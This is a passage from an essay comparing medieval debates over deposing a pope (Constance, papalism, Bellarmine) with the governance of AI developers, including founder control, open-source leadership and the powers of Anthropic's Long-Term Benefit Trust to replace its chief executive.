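| French | 40 | 21 | 20 |
| German | 30 | 16 | 15 |
| English | 20 | 11 | 10 |

If everyone voted as an individual, the Italians could save or depose a pope by themselves. Under voting by nations they can only block a decision, and so can the ten English delegates, who make up 5% of the assembly. The English had usually counted as part of the German nation at earlier gatherings, so giving them a separate vote was a political decision.

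The method of voting may have mattered more than any argument. Provvidente writes in *The Causa of Johannes Falkenberg and Synodal Praxis* that John decided to leave when he realized that voting by nations had made his Italian majority useless. An assembly of an AI developer's staff and users would also have to choose whether to count votes by person or by group. Counting by person would give the users complete control, while counting by group would give a few thousand employees a veto.

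As for the fifth premise, Constance did hand power back. It added six deputies from each nation to the cardinals electing the new pope, but "for this time only". Florida International University's *That the election of the Roman pontiff may be begun* reproduces the decree. Martin then presided over the last sessions and dissolved the council himself. The Council of Basel, which opened in 1431, is less reassuring. Crowder writes that its members used Haec Sancta to make exaggerated claims for councils over popes. Morrissey points out that Basel wanted to curb patronage but needed it to win supporters. An assembly is safer if it has one narrow task and a closing date, but Haec Sancta also contained limits, and they didn't stop Basel's members from making exaggerated claims.

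Even an assembly that satisfied all five premises would need someone to enforce its decisions. Crowder mainly argues that Haec Sancta ended nothing by itself, and that it took another two and a half years to gather enough political support to restore a single pope. The morning after the council discovered that John had fled, its protector, the German king Sigismund, rode around the city with trumpeters and promised safety to everyone who stayed. Without that promise, the council might have broken up before it could pass Haec Sancta.

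### Who would be the body at an AI developer?

Applying the theory to an AI developer is an analogy, and the hardest part is identifying who makes up the body. The closest legal equivalent is a membership with the right to elect and remove directors. In California, 5% of a nonprofit's members can call a special meeting without waiting for the board.

Debian is a volunteer project that maintains a free operating system. Under its constitution, its roughly one thousand developers elect a leader each year and can recall that leader by a vote, which any developer can force with five seconders. They tried to recall the leader in 2006, after a dispute over an outside plan to pay some contributors, but the leader stayed in office. Debian's developers know one another's work and have an obvious claim to be the body entitled to remove the leader. The far larger number of people who only use the system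 have no vote.

Large memberships can be much more passive. Members of the National Rifle Association, the American gun-rights group, elected its board throughout Wayne LaPierre's three decades as leader, but never used their votes to change the board and remove him. He resigned in January 2024, days before the trial in a misspending case brought by New York's attorney general.

An AI developer would also have to decide whom to admit as members. If anyone could join for $50 and 10,000 people did, a rival or an investor could gain a majority by recruiting slightly more people and paying their fees. That would take about $500,000, far less than control of such a company is worth. If the board approved each application instead, it would be choosing the people who judge it. A waiting period before new members could vote would help, but it would exclude recent arrivals from the decision.

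The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has avoided the problem by having no members. Its volunteer editors help select some of the trustees, but the board makes the appointments. In December 2015 the board removed James Heilman, a trustee whom the editors had elected that year. They elected him again in 2017. The editors' votes influenced who joined the board but could not prevent his removal. Wikipedia's readers, who far outnumber its editors, take no part in choosing trustees.

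Staff are a more natural body for an AI developer. They see the leader's conduct up close, and a company cannot run without them, as OpenAI's staff showed with their letter in November 2023. It is also clear who belongs to the staff, except in the case of contractors. But staff depend on the chief executive for their jobs, and many own shares whose value a removal could destroy. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company's founders and employees can together overrule its trust, so Anthropic may already have something close to a staff veto. Such a veto gives no say to people who aren't on the payroll, including those who would suffer most if a model did serious harm.

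Judging by Facebook's experience, users are too numerous and too loosely attached to act as a body. From 2009 Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies, but the result bound the company only if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, 88% of them against a package that would end the voting system. Facebook had about a billion users, so turnout fell roughly 300 million short, and the company went ahead with the package. A threshold low enough to make the vote binding would have let fewer than one user in a thousand decide for the rest.

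A citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot, avoids some of these problems. Nobody can buy a place in it, and its members have time to study the question. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried related methods, but neither gave participants a say over who ran the company. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans, and nobody from other countries, to help write principles for a model's behavior. The same year OpenAI funded ten teams to test ways of gathering public views on how its models should behave.

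Sam Altman proposed something closer to Gerson's idea in 2016, when he told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. OpenAI never created that board, and the Foundation's directors still choose their own successors.

Citizens chosen by lot would have influence, one part of Schizer's test of a good overseer, if the charter gave it to them. They would have hardly any information of their own, which is another part of the test, and would have to learn about a leader's conduct from the company or its staff. The most promising design may be a small assembly that meets every year on a fixed date, hears from employees in private, and decides only whether the leader stays. The board would still choose the successor, so the assembly could not install its own candidate. Removal would require a large majority of the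 assembly, since its members would know less than the directors about what would follow.

However, if a board chooses its own members, normally only its directors can adopt such a design, and they would be giving a new body power over a leader they had chosen. John XXIII called the Council of Constance because Sigismund pressed him to, and he probably expected it to confirm him as pope. An AI developer's directors would need similar pressure from a regulator or a major funder, or similar confidence that the new body would support their leader.

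## The view that no one inside may judge the leader

Papalism, the doctrine that the pope has no judge on earth, denies that an assembly like the Council of Constance can depose him. Its practical argument is that a leader cannot govern people who can depose him. A pope had to discipline bishops, refuse favors to kings and settle disputes. If the people he ruled against could put him on trial, he would have to keep them happy, and those he most needed to punish would have the most reason to accuse him.

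Avitus, a bishop in Gaul, made a related argument around the year 500, after enemies of Pope Symmachus had gone to the king of Italy and accused the pope of misconduct. *Infallibility and the "Prima Sedes a nemine iudicatur" principle* (Dujić, 2023) quotes Avitus's warning to the senators of Rome that an attack on the pope would endanger "the episcopate itself", because if the faithful could bring down the pope, no other bishop would be safe.

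There is also some evidence that one deposition leads to another. *Nisi deprehendatur a fide devius* (Sol, 2019) describes how a synod under the emperor Otto I deposed Pope John XII in December 963 for sacrilege, violence and other offenses. Within three months John was back in Rome, where a new synod condemned his replacement. John died in May 964, the Romans elected Benedict V, and Otto removed Benedict in June. But Otto was an outsider with an army, so the episode is better evidence for protecting a leader from outsiders than for forbidding the church to judge its own head.

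Papalists also argued against the theory that the whole church outranks the pope. They said that if neither clergy nor laypeople are competent to judge the pope, then the church, which consists of both, isn't competent either. The fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham presented this argument, among rival opinions, in a dialogue that appears in the British Academy's *Part 1, Book 6, chapters 1-15*. The conclusion doesn't follow if authority belongs to the members jointly, as conciliarists held, so papalists had to rely on the claim that the pope's power came from God.

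### The maxim and its exception

The papalist maxim is "the first see is judged by no one", the first see being Rome. Supporters of Symmachus gave it a false history by inventing a synod at which three hundred bishops considered the case of an earlier pope, Marcellinus, who had burned incense to pagan gods during a persecution. The bishops refused to condemn him and told him to judge himself. According to Sol, nobody in the Middle Ages seems to have suspected the forgery, and Gratian included the story in his *Decretum*, the standard collection of church law, in about 1140. The forgery undermines the claim that the early church had always accepted the pope's immunity, though it doesn't refute the argument for immunity itself.

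Gratian also included a canon, *Si papa* ("If the pope"), that adds an exception. Under it, no one may rebuke a pope, even one so negligent that he leads crowds of people to hell with him, "unless he be found deviating from the faith". According to one twelfth-century commentary, the reason is that a sinful pope is still a member of the church, though a rotten one, while heresy breaks the church's unity. A modern charity could similarly distinguish between a leader who runs it badly and one who abandons its purpose.

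Church lawyers then argued about how wide the exception was. Rufinus held that a pope could be judged only if he persisted in his error after repeated warnings. Huguccio, writing between 1188 and 1190, added notorious crimes, because a pope who openly stole or kept a mistress and ignored warnings would scandalize the church much as a heretic would. But he allowed a charge of heresy only if the pope held a doctrine that the church had already condemned, did not deny holding it, and refused to give it up, so a pope could avoid the charge by inventing a new heresy or lying about an old one.

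Huguccio also saw that there was nobody to hear a case against the pope. He asked which church anyone could report him to, when the pope was himself the church. However, a later commentator, Johannes Teutonicus, held that a pope could not decree himself immune from a charge of heresy, since that would endanger everyone.

### Three ways round the maxim

The easiest way to replace a pope without judging him is for him to resign. Under canon 332 of the present code, a resignation must be free and properly made known, but nobody has to accept it. As the Library of Congress (2013) explained after Benedict XVI announced his resignation, "the Pontiff presents his resignation to no one." In the statement reprinted by The Boston Pilot, Benedict declared "with full freedom" that he was giving up the office and set the hour at which it would become vacant. Gregory XII's resignation in 1415 spared the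 Council of Constance having to judge him.

However, a pope can resign only if he is willing and able to. The Catholic Review reports that the church has no special law for an incapacitated pope, and that some canon lawyers want one. Pope Francis said in 2022 that he had signed a resignation years earlier in case illness left him unable to serve. He had consented in advance, but someone would still have had to decide that he was ill enough for the resignation to take effect.

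In 1511 the Italian theologian Tommaso de Vio, known as Cajetan, proposed a way to remove a pope who would not resign. Almain wrote his defense of conciliarism in reply the next year. Cajetan held that a heretical pope remains pope until the church acts. He argued that the church must be able to separate itself from such a pope, because Scripture commands Christians to avoid a heretic after two warnings. When the church elects a pope, it uses what Cajetan called a "ministerial power" to join a man to the papacy, which does not make it the pope's superior. It can use the same power to separate the man from the office. If the pope refused to call a council for this purpose, the cardinals, the emperor or the bishops could call one, but that council could not govern the church in any other way.

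Robert Bellarmine, a Jesuit theologian and cardinal born in 1542, thought that separating a pope from his office amounted to judging him. In a chapter translated in The WM Review's *'Ipso facto'*, he pointed out that a pope who deposes a bishop also only separates a man from an office, yet everyone agrees that this makes the pope the bishop's superior. He added that removing someone against their will is a punishment, which only a superior can impose. He also rejected the comparison with elections, because cardinals who elect a pope exercise power over a man who is not yet pope, while a council that deposed one would exercise power over the pope himself.

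Bellarmine's last objection, that the power to appoint does not by itself include the power to remove, also applies to the view that a lawful board vote is enough. On that view, the board's right to dismiss a chief executive follows from its right to appoint one. Boards usually have both powers, but only because statutes and bylaws grant them.

Bellarmine's own solution was that a manifestly heretical pope loses his office by his own act, before anyone passes sentence, so nobody needs to depose him. He thought that a pope probably could not become a heretic, but he reasoned that if one did so openly, he would no longer be a Christian, and so no longer a member of the church, and a person cannot head a body he does not belong to. The church could then judge and punish him without breaking the maxim, because he would no longer be pope. Bellarmine did not extend this to secret heresy, since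 nobody can judge what is hidden.

Automatic loss of office can cast doubt on what a leader does before anyone establishes that the office was lost. Bellarmine cited a ruling by the fifth-century pope Celestine I that Nestorius, a bishop of Constantinople, could not validly depose anyone once he had begun to preach heresy. If a modern leader's tenure ended automatically in March and nobody established this until September, every contract and dismissal in between would be in doubt. Courts often uphold the acts of someone who appeared to hold an office, but an organization that adopts automatic removal should deal with the problem in advance.

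### Who declares the fact

Both theories still need someone to establish that the pope is a heretic. Cajetan gave this task to a council. Bellarmine's theory relies on the heresy being manifest, or plain to everyone, as it might be if a pope publicly converted to another religion. More likely, the pope would insist that his teaching was orthodox, and many bishops would agree with him. Bellarmine wrote that a general council ought to meet if a pope was suspected of heresy, in a passage quoted in The WM Review's *Bellarmine does not teach councils are necessary for ipso facto loss*.

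The seventeenth-century theologian John of St. Thomas argued that individuals could not settle the matter for themselves. Dujić quotes him as saying that there would be "great confusion" if a private person's warning were enough, since nobody else would have to accept it. The example of the sedevacantists, a small group of Catholics, supports his argument. Citing Bellarmine, they have concluded for themselves that the popes since Pius XII, who died in 1958, were heretics and not true popes, while the rest of the church continues under those popes.

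Present church law doesn't solve the problem. Canon 1404 repeats that the first see is judged by no one. A commentary that Dujić quotes accepts that a heretical pope would lose his office, but adds that the canon doesn't specify who would determine that he was a heretic.

Popes also tried to stop their subjects from looking for a judge. In 1460 Pius II issued the bull *Execrabilis*, which banned appeals from the pope to a future council and condemned them as "erroneous and detestable", in the translation reprinted by the Internet Medieval Sourcebook. Pius complained that people made such appeals to escape punishment for their offenses, and he cited Christ's instruction to Peter to feed his sheep. He also ridiculed the idea of appealing to a body that did not yet exist and might not meet for years. This objection would have been much weaker if popes had kept to the schedule of councils in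 *Frequens*.

In the following century, the Spanish theologians Melchor Cano and Bartolomé Carranza defended the papalist position and rejected any conciliar power over a reigning pope, according to Izbicki. But a ban works only on people who accept the authority of whoever issues it. Tietze (2009), in *Die Bulle Execrabilis Pius’ II. aus dem Jahr 1460 und ihre Auswirkungen*, writes that after 1449 people repeatedly appealed to a future council, to the pope, or to the pope once he was better informed. Martin Luther appealed to a council in 1518 despite the ban.

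### Founder control

The closest modern counterpart to papalism is founder control, in which nobody inside an organization can remove the founder who leads it. This is only an analogy, but the argument for immunity is similar. When Google prepared to go public in 2004, its founders kept shares with ten votes each and told investors that this would make it harder for outsiders to take over or influence the company. They wanted to be free to make decisions that might take years to produce results.

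Founder control can do what its defenders promise. Yahoo offered about $1 billion for Facebook in 2006, and Mark Zuckerberg refused although other directors leaned toward selling. Facebook's parent company, Meta, was later worth more than a thousand times as much. An AI developer's founder could refuse to release a dangerous model when investors wanted the revenue. But the same voting power would protect a founder who released it over everyone's objections, so founder control helps the mission only as long as the founder's judgment is good. Anthropic's co-founders have special votes of this kind, though trustees choose most of its board.

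The main drawback is that nobody can correct a founder who is wrong. In 2019, Meta's outside shareholders cast about 68% of their votes for a proposal to have an independent chair instead of Zuckerberg. The proposal failed because he held a majority of all the votes.

Immunity can also protect a leader from factions. Many open-source projects, which let anyone use and change their code, have had a "benevolent dictator for life", usually the founder, who makes the final decision when contributors disagree. Guido van Rossum did this for the programming language Python for more than two decades. His authority spared the project frequent votes on technical questions, but it also made him a target for people who lost arguments. In July 2018, after a bitter dispute over a small addition to the language, he stepped down without naming a successor. The developers took until December to settle on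 an elected council of five, which they can dismiss by a two-thirds vote.

WordPress is the software behind a large share of the world's websites. Its co-founder Matt Mullenweg personally controls the site that distributes its updates and add-ons. In September 2024, during a dispute with the hosting company WP Engine, he cut off that company's access, and in December a federal judge ordered him to restore it. In January 2025 he deactivated the accounts of five people, including a prominent contributor who had called for an end to one-person leadership. The danger in the papalist argument is that a leader whom no one can remove may still have the power to exclude critics.

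Open-source contributors can escape a leader's control by copying the code and starting a rival project, known as a fork. The threat of a fork gives even a permanent leader a reason to listen to them. Staff who leave a closed AI developer can't take its models or computers with them, so founder control there is harder to escape.

### Rules that avoid judging the leader

An organization can also write rules that end a leader's tenure without anyone having to judge the leader. These invented examples differ in how much fact-finding they leave to others.

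| What ends the leader's tenure | Who must still find the facts |
|---|---|
| The end of a six-year term | Nobody |
| A 75th birthday | Nobody, if the birth date is on record |
| A criminal conviction | A criminal court, before the rule applies |
| No outside safety audit by March 31 | The auditor, who decides whether to sign |
| Incapacity | Doctors, and whoever chooses them |
| Abandoning the mission | Someone who can interpret the mission and judge the leader's conduct |
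| A signed resignation | Nobody, unless the leader claims to have signed under pressure |

Fixed terms need the least fact-finding, but they remove good leaders along with bad ones and do nothing about a leader who becomes dangerous in the first year. If the board can renew the term, it still has to judge the leader, although refusing to renew is less of an accusation than dismissal. Under Delaware law, directors and officers normally stay in office until someone replaces them, so a deadlocked board could leave a leader in place long after the term had ended. A careful rule would state that the post becomes vacant on the last day of the term and name a temporary replacement.

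A founder's extra votes can expire too. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a US Securities and Exchange Commissioner, compared companies whose founders had permanent extra votes with companies whose founders' extra votes had an end date. Seven years or more after going public, the companies with permanent extra votes traded at a significant discount to the others. This fits the idea that a founder's judgment is most valuable early on, but it doesn't prove that permanence caused the discount, since founders who accept an end date may differ in other ways.

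Age limits are just as easy to apply. Cardinals lose their vote in papal elections at 80, regardless of whether they are still fit to choose a pope. Bishops must offer to resign at 75, but the pope decides whether to accept, so that rule still requires a judgment. Age limits are of little use against young founders. Sam Altman, born in 1985, would not reach a limit of 75 until 2060.

Automatic lapse of office works only if someone can establish that the triggering event has happened. Under canon 194 of Catholic church law, anyone who publicly abandons the faith loses their church office by the law itself, but the loss can be enforced only after a competent authority has declared that the person abandoned the faith. Such an authority exists for an ordinary priest but not for a pope. An AI developer that wanted its leader to lose office for "abandoning the mission" would likewise have to name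 someone to declare that this had happened.

The audit rule in the table is more promising because the leader must leave unless the audit arrives on time, so nobody has to prove that the leader did anything wrong. But it gives the auditor great power, and a leader who chooses the auditor could defeat it. Succession plans can also fail to remove a leader. In January 2026 the developers of Linux, the operating system that Linus Torvalds created, adopted a plan for replacing him, in a file named "conclave". If the people who run the main code repository become unwilling or unable to do the work, an organizer must open a discussion among senior developers within 72 hours. The plan gives nobody the job of deciding whether a leader who wants to stay has become unable to do the work.

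A leader can also agree in advance to resign. Delaware law lets a director sign a resignation that takes effect when a stated event happens. The statute expressly allows the director to make the resignation irrevocable if it is triggered by failing to win a specified share of the vote for re-election. For other events, a leader might try to withdraw the resignation before it took effect.

Without an advance agreement, a leader whom nobody can remove can ask for a high price to leave. In 2019 Adam Neumann, whose shares had carried extra votes, gave up control of the office company WeWork as part of a rescue by the investor SoftBank. The deal included a $185 million consulting fee for him. The medieval church called the problem simony, the buying and selling of church offices. Benedict IX gave up the papacy in 1045, and Sol notes that people suspected him of selling it to his successor, Gregory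 VI. Gregory then faced a charge of simony at a synod the following year. A negotiated exit can also leave the original complaint unexamined, so staff may never learn whether it was true, and the leader's next employer may not hear of it.

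## The view that appointed trustees should hold the power

Supporters of trusteeship prefer to give power to a small body of outsiders who own no shares in the organization and don't work there. The trustees' main job is to choose and remove directors, so they can replace directors who keep a failing chief executive. Supporters prefer this to a founder with permanent control, who answers to nobody, or an assembly of staff or members, which may be too large or too dependent on the leader to act.

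The main argument for giving trustees this power is that they can be kept free of any financial stake in the decision. Anthropic went public at a value of about $1.5 trillion. If investors took the chief executive's dismissal badly and the shares fell by 10%, shareholders would lose about $150 billion. Directors and employees who own shares would therefore have a reason to believe that whatever the chief executive had done wasn't so bad. A trustee without shares would lose nothing. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* similarly explains that its trustees are insulated from any financial interest in the company because they have to balance the public's interests with those of stockholders.

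Trustees' narrow role also makes it easier for them to dismiss a chief executive. Directors regularly approve the chief executive's plans, so a vote to dismiss can look like an admission that they approved the wrong ones. Trustees have less to defend, although they picked the directors who approved the plans.

But trustees who have no stake in a dismissal also lose nothing by leaving a bad leader in place. By Schizer's test of a good overseer, they have influence but may lack the incentive to monitor the leader and the information to judge the leader's performance. They act out of conscience or concern for their reputations, which may be enough for people who took the job because they worry about AI. But replacing a board is unpleasant, and trustees can always find a reason to delay.

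### Who the trustees are

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of Anthropic's directors, has seats for five trustees. The existing trustees fill these seats by majority vote after notifying the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely.

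In late October 2026 the trust had four trustees and one vacancy. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, names the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health expert who chairs the trust; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Stubbs had joined that month, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic announced in January, was no longer a trustee.

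The trust is therefore self-perpetuating, like most charity boards. But because its terms are short, a majority can soon drop a colleague by declining to renew their term, without proving anything. They could do this to a trustee who had stopped paying attention or to one who was asking awkward questions.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". An experienced outsider can recognize when a chief executive has lied about money or bullied staff, but if the complaint is that the company misread a safety test, most of these trustees would need someone else to tell them whether that was true.

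The trustees also depend on others to learn that there is a problem. Under the 2023 arrangements, Anthropic had to notify the trust of actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Such notices would alert the trustees to a merger but not to a faked test result. The trustees choose directors and advise the board and management, so they presumably hear a good deal about the company, but mostly from the people they might have to replace. A right to question employees in private, with a small staff to follow up the answers, would help them more than a longer list of required notices.

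### From the trust to a new chief executive

The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company's filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions, but this seems true only in that the trust can change who makes them.

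The trust's power comes from its Class T stock. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described the stock as carrying a right to elect a gradually increasing number of directors, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven. To replace the chief executive, the trustees would first have to make sure that these four directors were willing to act. The four would then have to win a vote of the whole board, which would also choose the successor.

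In late October the trust's directors were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat was empty. The other three directors were Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital.

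An empty seat could decide the outcome by leaving the board tied. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), explains that the chief executive broke ties under the charter Anthropic had shortly before it went public. Delaware law permits such a rule because a certificate of incorporation can give some directors more voting power than others. The table assumes that the present charter keeps the rule, that Amodei may vote on his own dismissal, and that all three directors outside the trust's seats support him.

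| The trust's directors | For dismissal | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in office, all for dismissal | 3 | 3 | Amodei breaks the tie and stays |
| Four in office, all for dismissal | 4 | 3 | Dismissal passes |
| Four in office, one supports Amodei | 3 | 4 | Dismissal fails unless the trust replaces that director |

If Razavi voted for dismissal, the trust's three directors would not need a fourth. Otherwise the trustees would have to fill the empty seat before the board voted, and a leader who feared dismissal would have a reason to want them to delay.

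The trustees may not be free to choose all four of the trust's directors. One is a "designated" director, and when the trustees appoint this person or remove them without cause, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and put the matter to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网. Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires an independent nominating committee, but it exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over its board, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. That exemption allows Amodei to take part in the committee's decisions about the designated director.

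The trustees can therefore freely fill only three of the seven seats. The founders normally decide the election for another three. If the committee objects to the trust's choice for the remaining seat, the employees decide. This seems to be why Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Class E stock gives employees other than the co-founders a vote on certain limited matters. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that anyone who leaves for a rival loses this stock, which at least prevents a competitor from gaining votes by hiring employees. But employees asked about the designated director during a dispute would know that their answer might decide who ran the company. Many of them also own ordinary shares, so the decision could return to people with the financial interest that the trust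 was meant to avoid.

The trustees can bypass the employees if they have cause to remove the designated director, such as a bribe taken to protect the chief executive. The committee's check applies only to removals without cause, so a director who simply trusted the chief executive too much would be harder to remove.

Even after a successful vote, Amodei would remain a director unless the founders or a court removed him, because the trust has no power over his seat. His successor would report to a board that included Amodei and his sister.

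### The founders' votes and the later board

A single Class F share gives the founders 50.1% of general votes, and selling more ordinary stock does not reduce that percentage. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share has no claim on profits and belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own.

A majority of the continuing founders decides how to vote the share. While all seven remain, a majority is at least four, so the Amodeis would need two of the other five. If the founders cannot form a majority, their votes generally follow the proportions in which Class A shareholders vote, so public investors could decide who fills the three seats, including Amodei's own. Amodei would still have some influence over that vote because he votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies.

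Ten years after the offering, the founders can choose to give up their special votes. The votes end automatically if fewer than three founders remain. Anthropic's board will then become staggered, with directors divided into three groups of similar size and serving three-year terms. Most large American companies have abandoned staggered boards this century and now elect every director each year. Anthropic said it wanted to preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

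Staggering the board could weaken the trust just as the founders' departure made it more important. Under section 141(k) of Delaware law, discussed earlier, shareholders can by default remove members of a staggered board only for cause. The section also provides that when a class of stock has elected a director, only that class votes on removing the director without cause. Public shareholders therefore could not remove the trust's directors without cause, but this rule alone doesn't free the trust from having to show cause.

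Anthropic could use the certificate of incorporation to let the trust remove its directors without cause, either by exempting them from staggered terms or by allowing such removal despite those terms. Some evidence supports the second possibility. The prospectus gives the trust general authority to elect and remove its directors, and the special check on removing the designated director without cause would make little sense if the trust could never remove anyone that way. But this evidence concerns the present board, whose members do not serve staggered terms. Only explicit wording in the certificate would settle whether the power continues unchanged after the founders leave.

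Having to show cause for removing directors could delay the trustees by years. Suppose the board's seven seats are elected in groups of two, two and three, one group each year, and the trust holds one seat in each of the first two groups and two in the third. New trustees find that all seven directors are protecting a dangerous chief executive, so they must replace all four of the trust's directors to win a vote. If they can remove directors without cause, they could do this the same week, unless the committee objected to the change in the designated seat. If they need cause and cannot prove it, they must wait for three annual elections, with the third held two years after the first.

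### Who can end the trust

In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained more seats, because Anthropic expected that the company would have less need to experiment and that more would be at stake. Anthropic did not state how large the supermajorities were.

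*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) starts from this point. The trust agreement was secret, so outsiders could not tell how many investors it would take to override the trustees. If a few big shareholders were enough, the trust would have power only as long as it never seriously annoyed them. The lawyers said that the company and certain groups of stockholders could enforce the agreement, but Stein-Perlman did not know what that meant in practice.

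Stein-Perlman then obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware. He reported in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the only moderately important news in it was the voting thresholds for changing the trust. He was slightly reassured to find nothing worse, but wrote that his concerns "all still stand in some form". As of October 7, 2026, loops could find no clause in the current certificate that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism had to be in the still-private trust agreement.

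Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements on October 26, as exhibits to its registration statement, but it could have published them much earlier. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, also operates through a Delaware trust without a charitable purpose, and it publishes its trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2025). An irrevocable trust's terms can still change, as this one's did twice in 2025.

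Ending Anthropic's trust reportedly requires 85% of the votes of ordinary shareholders. This fits the 2023 account, by which the required supermajority should now be high because the trust had already gained its majority of the board. The trust can also step aside if the board approves.

An 85% rule lets the holders of slightly more than 15% of the votes save the trust. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock, by Zinner's figures, but they hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote. If the rule counts only Class A votes, neither company can vote to end the trust or save it, and the founders and employees who hold Class A stock would matter much more. If the rule requires 85% of all voting shares rather than of the votes cast, everyone who doesn't vote helps the trust. Small investors in American companies typically vote only about 30% of their shares, so a company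 with many of them might not reach 85% even if nobody voted to keep the trust.

These disclosures answer much of Stein-Perlman's objection. A few investors cannot quietly abolish the trust, and it already has the right to elect a majority of the board. The check on the designated director is a better reason for doubt, because the founders and employees can use it without ending the trust or winning 85% support.

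There is also no public example of the trustees removing a director whom management wanted to keep. They have appointed directors, including Narasimhan in April 2026, whom Daniela Amodei warmly welcomed in Anthropic's announcement. An appointment that pleases management is weak evidence of what the trustees would do in a conflict with management.

### Removing a trustee

Trustees can decline to renew a colleague who is at fault, but if most of them are at fault, someone has to go to court. The classic English authority is *Letterstedt v Broers* (1884), an appeal from the Cape Colony to the Privy Council in London. A daughter who was a beneficiary under her father's will wanted to remove the board that administered his estate, after years of hostility and complaints about its charges, and the judges removed it. Lord Blackburn wrote that the main guide had to be "the welfare of the beneficiaries",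 so a court following this test doesn't need proof of dishonesty. Hostility alone was not enough, but it counted if it arose from the way the trustees had run the trust.

American law gives judges a more definite list. Section 706 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some form, lets the settlor (the person who created the trust), a co-trustee or a beneficiary ask a court to remove a trustee. The court can do so for:

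- a serious breach of trust;
- a lack of cooperation among trustees that substantially impairs the trust's administration;
- unfitness, unwillingness or persistent failure to do the job well, if removal best serves the beneficiaries;
- a substantial change of circumstances or a request from all the main beneficiaries, if removal serves the beneficiaries, fits the trust's purposes and leaves a suitable successor available.

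Delaware has not adopted the code, but its own statute covers similar ground, including hostility that threatens the efficient running of a trust.

Both approaches rely heavily on beneficiaries, and a purpose trust has none. It is much easier for a judge to compare what two trustees would do for a widow who needs an income than what they would do for "the long-term benefit of humanity", the aim in Anthropic's charter. A court could still remove a trustee who took bribes or stopped attending meetings, but it would probably hesitate to remove one for being too patient with a chief executive, which may be the more likely failure.

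Somebody must also bring the case. English judges long refused to uphold most private purpose trusts because nobody could ask a court to enforce them. Modern statutes solve this by letting the trust document name an enforcer, and section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code lets a court appoint one if the document does not.

At Anthropic, as Morley and colleagues explained in 2023, the trust's enforcers are the company itself and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. This protects investors from reckless trustees but does much less for the public. The company and its investors would have good reason to sue if the trustees replaced good directors on a whim. They would have less reason to sue if the trustees ignored evidence that the chief executive was hiding a dangerous model, because that chief executive would be managing the company and many investors would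 be glad to see the model on sale.

An organization could correct the imbalance by naming another enforcer with the opposite interest, such as a safety research institute or a retired judge, and setting aside money for lawyers. The enforcer's only task would be to sue trustees who failed to act. Someone would have to choose the enforcer too, but that choice matters less because someone who can only sue is less dangerous than someone who can replace a board.

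### The Ben & Jerry's board

The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried has pointed to the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's as a comparison. It is useful because the company's independent directors came into conflict with Unilever, the consumer goods company that bought it in 2000. The merger agreement created a board that was mostly independent of Unilever. The independent directors chose their own successors and had primary responsibility for the brand's social mission. Unilever kept control of finances and operations, and could appoint and remove the chief executive after consulting the board in good faith.

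In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Its parent company, Unilever, responded in June 2022 by selling the Israeli business to the local licensee, who could keep selling in the territories. Ben & Jerry's board sued to block the sale and accused Unilever of freezing directors' pay to put pressure on them. In August a federal judge refused to block the sale, finding that the harm the board feared was too speculative. The two sides settled in December.

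The board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements about Gaza. In March 2025 it also alleged that Unilever had decided to remove the chief executive, David Stever, because he supported the company's activism, and had done so without the consultation that the agreement required. A new chief executive took over that year, before a court could consider whether Unilever had consulted the board adequately.

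On paper, Anthropic's trustees are much stronger than the Ben & Jerry's directors, who protected a mission while someone else chose the chief executive. The trustees choose most of the directors who appoint Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic also has no parent company that could sell part of the business over its board's objections. But the trustees face some of the same practical difficulties. Management runs the company and controls most of the information, and a dispute over the designated director or the meaning of "cause" could last for months while the chief executive stayed in office.

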